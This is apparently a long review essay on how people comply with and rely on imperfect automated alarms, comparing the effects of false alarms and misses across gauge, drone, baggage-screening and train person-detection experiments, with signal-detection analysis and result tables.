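Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's 2006 technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, describes an experiment in which 32 University of Illinois students did two tasks at once. Later researchers usually cite the 2007 journal version. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball from reaching the edge of a box. They also watched a gauge, worked out its value from a bar and a needle, and pressed a key if the value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

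After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. A quarter of the students had no aid. The rest heard a synthetic voice whenever their aid signaled a failure. One group's aid was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told these students whether their aid would give false alarms or miss failures. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly.

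| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 (56%) |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Mean response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Mean response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

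Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they report a failure. A value of zero means they do no better than guessing.

Each imperfect aid made only one type of error, so the benchmark's prediction is unusually clear. Misses should not affect compliance, since every alarm from the miss-prone aid was correct, and its users did respond to alarms as fast as users of the perfect aid. They reasonably accepted fewer of its correct silences, 82% compared with 92% for the other imperfect aid. False alarms should lower compliance, and students did take about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid as to one from the perfect aid.

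The false-alarm-prone aid was never wrong when it stayed silent, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the voice sounded. Yet in the joystick task they steered significantly worse than users of the perfect aid, even before any alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had lowered reliance as well as compliance. Average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, but the difference was not significant, and there were only eight students in one group and seven in the other.

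Users of the false-alarm-prone aid may have looked up the permitted range in advance even if they fully trusted the aid when it was silent. They had to check the gauge on nine trials in ten, and the range changed every time, whereas users of the perfect aid never needed to read the gauge. The researchers doubted this explanation because these students were slow to decide after an alarm, so previewing the range can't have helped them much. But a student who had read the range early would still have needed time to work out the gauge's value.

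The detection results also only partly fit the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore an aid that often gives false alarms. Users of the false-alarm-prone aid still reported 93% of the failures it correctly flagged. They also reported a failure after 35% of its false alarms. The researchers took this as a sign of low compliance, but users of the perfect aid reported failures on only 7% of the trials without one. The rates imply that the average student with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted about 11 false alarms and overlooked about three real failures. Doubts about the aid slowed students down, but their accuracy suffered mainly because they sometimes accepted its false alarms.

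Students agreed with the false-alarm-prone aid on about 70% of trials and with the miss-prone aid on about 53% (published rates weighted by number of trials). Total agreement alone would be misleading here, because it would make the false-alarm-prone aid look more trusted even though it did more damage.

### Pilots, and a result in the other direction

Eye movements give more direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the gaze of student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges. When an alarm sounded while they were inspecting a target, pilots with a perfect aid took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges, and pilots with a miss-prone aid took 4.0 seconds. Pilots with a false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, nearly as long as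 unaided pilots took to notice a failure. The researchers estimated that these pilots then spent another 7.5 seconds checking that the alarm was real.

In these busy periods, pilots detected 92% of failures without an aid, 58% with the miss-prone aid and 42% with the false-alarm-prone aid. These percentages are rough because each pilot encountered only ten failures, but the gap between having no aid and having either aid is very large.

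The pilots' gaze also showed some loss of reliance. In quiet periods, they spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges with a perfect aid, 11.3% with one prone to false alarms and 18.6% with one prone to misses. The researchers suggested that false alarms had made pilots suspicious of the aid in general. But the aid prone to false alarms also missed one failure, so its users had some reason to check the gauges.

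In October 2007, Wickens and Colcombe reported nearly the opposite of the gauge experiment's result in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots steered with a joystick while an aid warned them of aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots used an aid that made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 encounters. Twelve others used one that made 16 false alarms and four misses, so both aids were right 75% of the time. The pilots whose aid made more false alarms were far better at detecting conflicts (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and steered somewhat better. They responded more slowly than the other group only when steering was easy.

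Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in detection, and the comparison is between two separate experiments. The direction of the result is easier to explain. By their counts for the simple two-level alert, the change lowered the PPV from 78% to 72% and raised the NPV from 71% to 82%, so pilots had slightly less reason to trust alarms but more reason to trust silence. In the gauge experiment, false alarms had lowered the PPV to 56%, at which point an alarm hardly changed the odds of a failure. A modest bias towards false alarms may therefore help even if an extreme one hurts.

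The two researchers warned against applying their result to aids whose alarms are mostly false, which would include the explosives detector in the earlier example, with a PPV of 27%. In a dissertation with four experiments on the same kind of display, Colcombe found that higher false alarm rates made people worse at their other task. The benefit to steering is therefore still very uncertain.

### Baggage images and the wording of an alarm

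In the gauge experiment, students heard a voice when the aid gave a false alarm, but had no sign of a miss until the screen flashed at the end of the trial. They might have reacted more to false alarms because false alarms were easier to notice than misses. *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (Rice and McCarley, 2011) describes two experiments with simulated X-ray images of baggage, designed to remove this difference.

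Young adults searched each image for a target with one of two equally reliable aids, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. At the start of every trial, a text message showed whether the aid had found a target, and a second message after the trial gave feedback. Misses were therefore as visible as false alarms, and participants learned of both at the same point.

In Rice and McCarley's first experiment, false alarms still led to poorer performance and less use of the aid than misses did. In the second, they presented the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, and the difference between the effects of false alarms and misses shrank. They concluded that false alarms stand out in people's minds even when they are not visually prominent, and that designers might encourage better use of an aid by rewording its messages.

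The wording result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark. If a message is right equally often under either wording, a person who cares only about the PPV and NPV should treat it the same way. The result fits better with the idea that people judge an aid by its explicit claims. Wrongly reporting a weapon is a memorable mistake, but merely drawing attention to something hardly counts as a mistake. Neutral wording may also weaken the advice, because a screener who forgives a vague message more easily might also find it easier to ignore when it is right.

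Later work on baggage tasks has not consistently confirmed that false alarms hurt performance more than misses. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found no evidence of this difference when the aid was 95% reliable. Reliability might explain part of the disagreement. CASRA (2021), a Swiss centre that studies security screening, notes that operators tolerate a few errors of either type, and the worry about a cry-wolf effect among professional screeners is also about frequent false alarms.

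### Why false alarms might affect trust in silence

Dixon and colleagues offered noticeability as one explanation for their result. They warned designers not to assume that operators will notice information just because it has serious consequences. This may well matter at a checkpoint, where misses can go unnoticed. But the first of the two baggage experiments shows that the asymmetry can arise without any difference in visibility.

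An alarm also requires the user to act. In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid interrupted students 72 times and the miss-prone aid only eight times, so the number of interruptions might explain why the two aids had different effects. This explanation does not fit the baggage task well, because that aid displayed a message on every trial and participants had to judge every image anyway. Alarms may still have felt more like a call to act than clearances did, but they did not interrupt people more often.

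People may instead have a single level of trust in an aid, which any error can lower. Rice found some support for this in 2009, when participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with aids of varying reliability. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley describe the rival view that false alarms and misses affect behavior through two independent kinds of trust, one in signals and one in their absence.

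Wiczorek and colleagues tested these ideas in 2012 with aids that made both types of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images of nine digits. A red or green cue before each image indicated "threat" or "no threat", and students received feedback after every answer. Two groups had cues with an NPV of 0.90 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. The other two groups had cues with a PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. Each comparison varied one value and held the other fixed, and in that case the benchmark rules out any spillover.

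Instead of counting agreements, they used the person's threshold for reporting a target,

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

where the rates are the person's own and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher c means more reluctance to report a target. The researchers then compared each student's threshold with and without cues:

compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

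reliance = c after a green cue − c without cues

A value of zero means that the cue had no effect on the threshold.

How often green cues were right (the NPV) had no significant effect on students' compliance with red cues, but how often red cues were right (the PPV) had a clear effect on their reliance on green cues (p = 0.004). When only 75% of red cues were right, students showed no reliance on green cues, although 90% of the green cues were right. They were ignoring useful information, since a green cue lowered the chance of a target from 50% to 10%.

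This result counts against the simplest version of the idea that people have a single level of trust in an aid. In both comparisons, the lower value reduced the aid's overall accuracy from about 92% to about 81%. If participants had tracked only how often the aid was right, they should have become warier of red cues when green ones were unreliable, just as they became warier of green cues when red ones were unreliable. The evidence for this difference is not very strong, however, because each comparison involved only 30 people and an effect on responses to red cues may have been too small to detect.

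The students also underused the aid. In the two groups with a value of 0.95, obeying every cue would have produced a d′ of 3.03, but students using both the cue and the image reached only 2.05 in the first block with cues and 2.39 in the second. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a pattern suggested by earlier research, in which people shift their threshold in the direction of the aid's advice but not far enough. People who appear to lose trust in an aid after it makes errors may therefore have already distrusted it considerably.

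### Fear of missing something

Wiczorek and colleagues proposed that people may fear missing a target more than reporting one that isn't there. Clearing an image because the aid raised no alarm risks a miss, so doubt about the aid, whatever its source, would make people stop relying on the absence of an alarm before they stop relying on alarms. In this explanation, severity matters through the harm people imagine from their own next mistake, not the harm done by the aid's past mistakes.

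An experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) has been cited as evidence that people are especially sensitive to misses, but people who respond to proportional changes in error rates would behave the same way. Compliance fell by about a quarter when the PPV dropped from 0.90 to 0.70, and reliance fell by about as much when the NPV dropped from 0.98 to 0.93. Although the drop in NPV was much smaller, the proportional increases in error were similar. The share of alarms that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were misses rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%.

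In 2016, Wiczorek and Meyer tried to change the fear directly. They gave 72 students a similar search for the digit 3, but let them give up points to see the image again after a one-second view. Half of the students were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system that showed red and green cues. The other half sorted two kinds of tissue with a "decision aid" that showed two shades of blue. In both groups, students gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 2 for a second look. A second look therefore raised their expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

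Students rechecked more often when the task was described as cancer screening than when it was described as sorting tissue, and the increase was larger for "no target" cues than for "target" cues. The description mattered mainly for students using the false-alarm-prone aid, who often rechecked both kinds of cue in the cancer version and did so far less in the tissue version. So false alarms also led students to recheck "no target" cues, but only when the stakes sounded high.

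Wiczorek and Meyer leaned towards fear of misses as the explanation, partly because students rechecked "no target" cues more often even when both cues were right 80% of the time. But students did the same with the tissue story, where neither answer was supposed to be worse. The researchers suspected that students still saw the digit 3 as a target. A simpler explanation may be that a 3 is easier to confirm than to rule out. One glimpse is enough to confirm it, while ruling it out means reading all nine digits, which is difficult in one second. Similarly, a screener can confirm a gun in an X-ray image by spotting it once, but has to search the whole image to rule one out.

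### Type and frequency without cost

The cancer experiment comes closest in this group to a test of severity, but the points stayed the same. The students responded to a description of the stakes, along with different colours and labels, and nothing worse happened to them if they missed a target. Participants in the 2012 experiment also lost 10 points for either mistake. In the other experiments, the type of error changed together with the number of alarms, the PPV or the NPV, so a stronger reaction to false alarms cannot show that people consider them worse or disregard how bad misses are.

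False alarms that make people trust an aid's silence less may do less damage at a checkpoint than in the gauge experiment. The false-alarm-prone aid in that experiment never missed a failure, so any extra watching while it was silent was wasted effort. A real explosives detector also misses threats, a quarter of them in the earlier example. If false alarms make screeners search images more carefully when the detector is silent, the line will move more slowly, but the screeners may also find some of the threats the detector missed.

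## Experiments that change what each error costs

If severity matters to people, they should use an aid differently when a miss becomes more serious and nothing else changes. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that some earlier differences between false alarms and misses might reflect how serious participants thought each error was. A few experiments set the severity of each error directly, with points, money or a story about the stakes. When misses were more serious, people usually became more willing to report a threat, but by much less than the stakes justified. There is less evidence that severity changes how far people defer to an aid, partly because the baggage-search experiments with the clearest payoffs gave participants no aid.

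### Points and an aid in one baggage task

In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018), participants searched simulated baggage images alone or with an aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. A points system encouraged each participant to be cautious, lenient or neutral about letting bags through. This is the experiment from Bartlett's thesis in which the aid was right 95% of the time.

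The two researchers wanted to know whether people agree more with an aid whose bias matches their own. This could have explained why false alarms did more damage than misses in Rice and McCarley's baggage experiments, since participants reluctant to report a target might have disliked an aid that reported too many. If so, a scoring system that made people more willing to report targets should have reduced the disadvantage of the false-alarm-prone aid, or even reversed it.

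Instead, participants gave target-present responses faster with the miss-prone aid, regardless of which bias the points encouraged. False alarms and misses did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy, so there was little difference for the points to change.

The faster responses make sense regardless of what each error costs, because alarms from a miss-prone aid are nearly always right and need less checking. The aid's high reliability may explain why no wider asymmetry appeared. If, for example, half the images contained a target and each aid made only one type of error, the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms would be right 91% of the time, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment. People would then have little reason to treat the two aids differently.

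The result counts against the matching explanation but leaves open whether the penalties for errors matter. A mild preference for a matching aid would have been sensible, since someone who loses many points by missing a target benefits from an aid that seldom misses. With aids this accurate, though, the advantage would be small and easy to overlook.

### Caution and deference

A penalty for misses could make screeners more cautious, so that they search more bags whatever the aid reports. It could also change their deference, meaning how much difference the aid's advice makes to them. The benchmark separates the two. Write P for the probability of a threat given the aid's advice, and L for how many times as likely the image would be if the bag held a threat than if it did not. The screener should search when

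L > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − P) / P.

The costs multiply this limit by the same factor after an alarm and after silence, so they cancel out of the ratio between the two limits:

limit after silence / limit after an alarm = [hit rate × (1 − false alarm rate)] / [false alarm rate × (1 − hit rate)].

For the explosives detector in the earlier example, the ratio is about 30, however serious a miss is. If misses became more serious, a sensible screener would therefore comply more and rely less, but would defer to the aid exactly as much as before. A screener who had lost trust in the aid would comply less and rely less.

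Telling caution from deference therefore requires measuring screeners' responses separately when the system raises an alarm and when it doesn't, and preferably also on some bags screened without the aid. *Knowing When to Pass* illustrates the difference with a study in which participants bet on basketball games with advice from an AI, and their pay depended on the results. When the AI was more reliable, participants relied more on its recommendations not to bet, but their overall readiness to bet did not change.

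### Penalties for a missed weapon

In *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training* (2008), Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan studied caution in people working without an aid. Of ninety students and local residents at Carnegie Mellon University, some looked for a weapon in X-ray images of bags and others for a fruit among vegetables. They saw each image for three seconds, chose to search or pass it, and then learned whether they had been right. One image in five contained a target.

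Participants judged 360 training images under one of three points schemes. The next day they judged 180 more, with new targets and no display of points. The table shows the schemes and how participants responded.

| | Equal points | Large reward for hits | Large penalty for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target found | +1 | +350 | +50 |
| Target missed | −1 | −50 | −350 |
| Needless search | −1 | −24 | −24 |
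| Harmless image passed | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Best threshold (ln β) | 1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Actual threshold, training | 1.71 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Actual threshold, next day | 2.16 | 1.94 | 1.21 |
| Sensitivity (d′), training | 2.35 | 2.31 | 1.94 |

A person chooses to search when L exceeds the threshold β. When ln β, the natural logarithm of β, is zero, the person searches whenever the image looks more like a dangerous bag than a harmless one. A higher ln β means the person is more reluctant to search.

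Under both unequal schemes, finding a target instead of missing it was worth 400 points, and passing a harmless image instead of searching it was worth 25. A miss was therefore 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and a search was worthwhile if the chance of a target exceeded 1/17, or about 6%. Since 20% of images contained a target, participants should have searched an image unless its appearance was at least four times as likely for a harmless image as for one with a target. With equal points, they should have searched only if its appearance was at least four times as likely for an image with a target as for a harmless one.

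The penalty for misses lowered people's threshold for searching a bag, but not nearly enough. In training, the threshold was 0.68 lower than with equal points, about a quarter of the ideal difference of 2.77. People still required an image to be about 2.8 times as likely to come from a dangerous bag as from a safe one before they searched it. The next day, the difference in thresholds was about a third of the ideal. The reward for hits created the same incentive, but its effect on the threshold was small and not significant, so describing the stakes as a loss evidently mattered.

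Even a quarter may overstate the useful change, because participants who faced the penalty were also worse at telling targets from harmless items, which by itself brings ln β closer to zero. Under the normal model, the group averages for training imply that the penalty group found no more targets than the equal-points group (about 67% in both) but searched more harmless images, with a false alarm rate of about 7% compared with 3%.

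At those rates, the penalty group would lose about 17 points per image, while searching every image without looking at it would have lost only about nine. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they show how much the remaining reluctance hurt the group's score. Garcia, Rafaï and Massoni (2017), in *Information Order Shifts Criterion Placement in Perceptual Decisions*, describe the same failure to adjust fully as a general bias in perceptual decisions with unequal stakes.

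The type of target mattered almost as much as the penalty. In training, ln β averaged 1.13 for weapons and 1.72 for fruit, although the points were the same. People may have been more willing to search for weapons because they imagined what a missed weapon could do. But the images also differed, and cluttered X-rays may have made people more suspicious than pictures of vegetables did.

### The same points in a second experiment

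Madhavan, Lacson and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Incentive Framing on Training and Transfer of Learning*, used the same three points schemes with baggage images, again without an aid. They recruited 75 people and added two groups that received no points. One of these groups had to work out the targets from feedback, while everyone else saw the possible targets before each block. The targets were sharp glass objects and metal tools, which appeared in 20% of the bags.

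The two groups with large stakes found more targets than the equal-points and no-points groups on both days. The group rewarded for hits also had the most false alarms, particularly on the second day, when the targets were new. The group penalized for misses had a similar hit rate with fewer false alarms. On the second day, the reward group could hardly tell dangerous bags from harmless ones (d′ of 0.05), while the penalty group did somewhat better (0.76).

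This reverses part of the 2008 result, in which the penalty made people readier to search and the reward barely did. In 2012, the reward made them report targets most freely. The response method may explain some of the difference. Participants in 2012 had four seconds to click on the target, and doing nothing counted as clearing the bag. Clicking on the wrong object in a dangerous bag counted as a miss, so a vague suspicion was of little use unless they could locate its cause.

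Madhavan and colleagues also describe the earlier effect of the penalty as much stronger for weapons than for fruit, but Lacson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in their 2008 analysis.

The self-taught group performed best on the second day. Its hit rate rose from 61% to 68%, and its false alarm rate fell from 24% to about 12%. Madhavan and colleagues suggest that these participants had formed a broad idea of what a threat looks like, while the others had learned to look for particular objects. Performance apparently depended more on what people had learned about the targets than on the points.

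The published thresholds do not match the published hit and false alarm rates, so the size of the shift is hard to compare with the benchmark. For the self-taught group in training, those rates imply a threshold c of about 0.2, but the article gives 1.24. The comparisons of hits and false alarms are better evidence, but they support conclusions only about the direction of the shift.

The points were also less closely tied to money than participants believed. The researchers told them that a higher score would bring a larger bonus, up to $6, but actually paid 50 cents for each block of 30 bags in which the participant judged at least half correctly. Someone who cleared every bag would have been right 80% of the time and earned the full bonus. Participants did not know this rule, but they saw their current bonus after every 60 bags and could have noticed that heavily penalized misses did not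 reduce it.

Madhavan and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment that did include an aid. Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan asked participants to maximize correct answers, minimize errors or do both, and told some of them how reliable the aid was. Participants who received both goals and the reliability information found the most targets with the fewest false alarms. However, they had no points or money at stake and could not do the task without the aid. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about whether people who can choose whether to use an aid defer to it more when errors cost more.

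### Stakes in a story

Wiczorek and Meyer's cancer-screening story made the stakes seem higher without changing the points, so a participant who cared only about points would have rechecked equally often with either story. Participants rechecked modestly more often with the cancer story, and the researchers tentatively linked the increase to a fear of misses. The story accounted for about 6% of the variation in rechecking that other factors in the analysis did not explain.

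Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, found that what may be a fear of misses can occur even when the stakes are low. Participants monitored a low-risk process with the help of a system that the researchers gave the neutral name "assistant system". The system's cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. In both groups, someone who made the better guess after a cue would be wrong 10% of the time.

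The groups still behaved very differently. People whose cues were usually right accepted the remaining uncertainty and acted, while those whose cues were usually wrong put a lot of effort into checking the underlying data. The pattern almost exactly matched that of an earlier study with a riskier task and an "alarm system". If a miss and a false alarm have equally serious consequences, neither group has more reason to check than the other. Günzler and Manzey conclude that people are generally reluctant to contradict a cue, whatever the risk. In any experiment without a low-risk version, this reluctance could look like a response to the severity of errors.

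Chancey and Handley varied risk more directly. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a signaling system that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group, and each used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. As Meyer's analysis predicts, more false alarms lowered compliance but not reliance, and more misses lowered reliance but not compliance.

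In the high-risk group, false alarms seemed to lower compliance by reducing trust, particularly in the system's purpose (what its designers built it to do). The researchers found no such link in the low-risk group. Chancey (2016) reported in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* that misses did not lower reliance through any kind of trust that participants rated.

These results concern how errors affect behavior. They don't show that people followed the system more or less when the risk was higher, and they are fairly weak evidence that risk changes the role of trust. If the groups were equal in size, each combination of risk and error type had 22 people. With groups that small, an effect can easily be significant in one and not in another by chance.

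### Paying for protection after a warning

In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) attached real money to both errors and measured responses to alarms and clearances separately. They gave 207 people at the University of Arkansas $25 each. Participants lost $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Buying protection raised average earnings when the chance of a black ball exceeded 25%. The task involved no visual search.

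Before deciding, participants received a hint about the ball's color from a randomly chosen cartoon gremlin. They knew how many gremlins in the group were honest, how many always answered "black" and how many always answered "white", but not which one had given the hint. Gremlins that always answered "black" produced false alarms, and those that always answered "white" produced misses. In a separate task, participants estimated the chance of a black ball after each hint. The researchers paid participants based on one of the 24 rounds.

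| Errors the hints could contain | True chance of loss after "white" | Average estimate | Paid for protection | True chance of loss after "black" | Average estimate | Paid for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| False alarms only | 0% | 21% | 28% | 51% | 67% | 81% |
| Misses only | 12% | 17% | 24% | 100% | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 11% | 31% | 41% | 54% | 56% | 88% |

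False alarms hardly changed compliance, which was sensible because a 51% chance of losing $20 easily justifies paying $5. But they reduced reliance. When only false alarms were possible, a "white" hint was always right, yet 28% of participants paid for protection against a loss that could not happen. Misses did not similarly affect compliance. The asymmetry from the detection experiments therefore appeared even when participants had only read about the errors and the task had no images or interruptions.

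The estimates suggest how the costs might produce this asymmetry. People doubted both kinds of hint even when the hints were certain to be correct. The possibility of misses lowered the average estimate after a correct "black" hint from 86% to 62%, still far above the 25% at which protection becomes worthwhile. The possibility of false alarms raised the average estimate after a correct "white" hint from 5% to 21%, close enough to 25% that many individual estimates could have crossed it. So when a miss costs more than a false alarm, general doubt about an aid may reduce reliance much more than compliance.

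This explanation would fit Wiczorek and colleagues' 2012 result only if their students privately treated a miss as worse, since the points for the two errors were equal. If it is right, though, people could be equally suspicious of alarms and silence while appearing to distrust mainly silence.

Participants also stated how much they would pay for a hint. They should have offered less as the expected cost of its errors rose, but they did not reduce their offers enough. For each extra dollar of expected cost, their offers fell about 42 cents too little for false alarms and 29 cents too little for misses. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance, and the false alarm figure was not itself statistically significant. Ugarov and colleagues think that many people failed to distinguish the two types of error. Neither attitudes to risk nor mistakes in estimating probabilities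 fully explained the results.

### Small payments and a bomb on an aircraft

Small payments can in principle pose the same problem as a checkpoint, because the benchmark depends on the ratio of the costs. In the 2008 experiment, the odds of a target were 1 to 4 and a miss was 16 times as bad as a false alarm, so passing an image had four times the expected cost of searching it. If one bag in 10,000 held a bomb, a miss would have to be about 40,000 times as bad as a false alarm to produce the same balance. A person following the benchmark would then use the same threshold in both places.

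Participants in the experiments adjusted too little to a cost ratio of 16, and screeners become more reluctant to report threats when threats are rare. A laboratory that raises the prevalence of threats to 20% and lowers the cost ratio to compensate may therefore keep the arithmetic the same but change behavior considerably.

The sums were also very small. In the 2008 experiment, the maximum bonus of $7 came to about 1.3 cents per image over the two days. Perhaps participants didn't think a better strategy was worth the effort, and larger payments would have changed their behavior more. The $20 loss in the gremlin experiment was larger, and many people bought protection they did not need. But they also knew the exact probabilities and had no image to search, so the size of the loss may not explain their greater caution.

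Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that a text message about an error doesn't compare with missing a threat at an airport. They also point out that screeners' incentives include possible promotion, penalties for missing threats, and heavy pressure to keep passengers moving. Points may resemble these incentives more closely than they first seem to, because a screener who misses a bomb does not personally pay for the damage. But screeners may also fear for passengers' lives or dread public blame, and a few dollars cannot reproduce that. Results differed between weapons and fruit even when the points were identical, which suggests that what a target means to people may affect them separately from the points attached to it.

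Multiplying every payoff by ten would keep the ratio fixed and show whether the absolute size of the stakes matters. The two baggage experiments with 350-point stakes varied the ratio and the wording instead.

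## Errors of the same type that differ in severity

Experiments that change the points or the story vary how bad a future mistake would be. They don't test how people react after an aid has made a dangerous error instead of a harmless one of the same type. In experiments on driverless trains and on image classification, people rated an AI lower after the more dangerous error. But the published results are only ratings, which are weak evidence of whether people would go on to follow the AI's advice.

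### Why type and severity need separate tests

A study that compares missed bombs with false alarms over hair dryers varies type and severity together. To separate their effects, a study needs four groups of screeners, who see either mild misses, severe misses, mild false alarms or severe false alarms. The errors must be equally frequent and equally easy to notice in every group. Comparing mild with severe errors of the same type then shows the effect of severity, and comparing misses with false alarms of equal severity shows the effect of type.

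If a study includes only mild false alarms and severe misses, the effects of error type and severity may even cancel out. For example, if people find false alarms more irritating but misses more frightening, an experimenter might see almost no difference between them. The small gap in agreement that Wang and colleagues found could be the net result of two larger, opposing effects.

Under the benchmark, a past error matters mainly as evidence about future errors. A screener who relies on an aid less after it misses a bomb than after it misses a pocketknife may be responding to the harm itself, or may suspect that the aid is bad at finding bombs in particular.

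### Missed people near railway tracks

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which laypeople judged an AI that marks people in footage from trains. Each experiment had 33 new participants, recruited through Dresden University of Technology. They watched 48 sequences of ten still images, each showing one to 15 people near the tracks. A transparent red ellipse covered each person the AI had supposedly detected. Müller placed the ellipses by hand rather than using a real AI, which gave her full control over the errors.

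Participants rated each image, watched the sequence again, then rated the AI's overall performance on it from 0 to 100 and explained that rating in writing. In an instruction video, Müller told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. By that standard, missing someone on a platform is as bad as missing someone on the rails.

In each experiment, the AI made mistakes in 32 of the 48 sequences. In the first experiment, half of those 32 contained "plausible" misses, in which the missed person was small, partly hidden, in poor contrast or in an unusual posture. The other half contained "implausible" misses of people in plain sight. The second experiment replaced the implausible misses with false alarms, such as an ellipse on a safety vest or a poster. The third compared plausible misses with and without an accompanying false alarm.

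The table shows the average ratings by the position of the missed person or wrongly marked object. "In the path" means the train would hit the person if it passed.

| Position | Exp. 1: plausible miss | Exp. 2: plausible miss | Exp. 2: false alarm | Exp. 3: plausible miss | Exp. 3: miss and false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the path, under 40 m | 36.3 | 38.3 | – | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| In the path, 40–80 m | 56.9 | 53.4 | – | 60.4 | 60.1 |
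| In the path, over 80 m | 62.3 | 56.6 | – | 67.7 | 60.5 |
| Outside the path, under 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Outside the path, 40–80 m | 76.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 74.1 |
| Outside the path, over 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 79.2 |

Danger affected the ratings more than anything else Müller examined. In the first experiment, participants gave the AI 36 points when it missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train, and 82 when it missed someone far away and out of danger. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.59, so the person's position accounted for 59% of the variation left after removing differences in how generously each participant rated. For the same misses in the later experiments, the effect sizes were 0.55 and 0.51.

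Part of this effect might come from visibility, because a person close to the train looks larger, so missing them is harder to excuse. But even at the same distance, participants took off 17 to 32 more points when the missed person was in the train's path. Position also mattered for the implausible misses, where the people were all in plain sight. Participants gave the AI about 45 points for missing those in the path and about 65 for missing those outside it.

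The comparison still does not isolate the effect of a person's position, because Müller could not change where people were in the footage. The dangerous scenes also differed in other ways. For example, those with large groups tended to show people crossing the tracks. The scenes alone did not lower the ratings, though, since the AI received about 95 points for error-free sequences of every kind.

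Those ratings also show that danger affected only how many points the AI lost for errors. Participants commonly started from full marks and subtracted points for errors, so the AI earned no extra credit for detecting someone who was especially important or hard to detect. If screeners judge an aid this way, missing a bomb would hurt its reputation more than missing a pocketknife, but it would get no more credit for finding a bomb than for finding a pocketknife.

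How long an error lasted mattered less than how dangerous it was. In the first experiment, participants gave about 69 points when the AI missed people in two of the ten images, and 55 to 58 when it missed them in three or more, including all ten. This is weak evidence about error rates over many bags, because the ten images showed a single unfolding scene.

### Misses that were hard to avoid

People only partly excused the AI for missing someone they could barely see themselves. Average ratings in the first experiment fell from 95.0 for perfect detection to 66.2 for these plausible misses and 53.9 for implausible ones. A plausible miss therefore lowered ratings by about 29 points, and an implausible one lowered them by only about 12 more.

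Müller checked whether the plausible misses had been too easy to spot. The AI received 56 points when the person was relatively easy to detect, 73 at intermediate difficulty, and 70 when the person was hardest to detect. The AI lost fewer points for the harder misses, but it still lost about 25 for missing even a barely visible person.

Plausibility does not seem to have excused the AI's misses right in front of the train. The AI received 36 points there for plausible misses and 45 for implausible ones, the reverse of the overall pattern. Müller did not test this difference, and it may depend on a few particular scenes.

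Plausible and implausible misses also differed in danger and timing. Small, distant people are hard to see, but a train also has more time to brake for them. They tended to appear early in a sequence, so a plausible miss often meant that the AI detected someone late. In an implausible miss, the AI often stopped detecting someone it had already detected, and many participants commented on this. Some of the extra 12 points may reflect danger or erratic behaviour rather than how easy the person was to see.

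The railway participants penalized the AI even for plausible misses, which suggests that baggage screeners may penalize an aid for missing a well-hidden bomb. But the railway participants saw the original image next to the marked one and knew where the people were, whereas a screener may never learn of a bomb that both they and the aid missed.

### Misses and false alarms in similar places

The second experiment shows how a difference in severity can look like an effect of error type. Overall, participants rated misses at 65.3 and false alarms at 78.8, a gap of 13.5 points. But the misses included people in the train's path, while only two of the 48 sequences had a wrongly marked object there. For errors outside the path, the average gap is about 4 points when the three distances are weighted equally.

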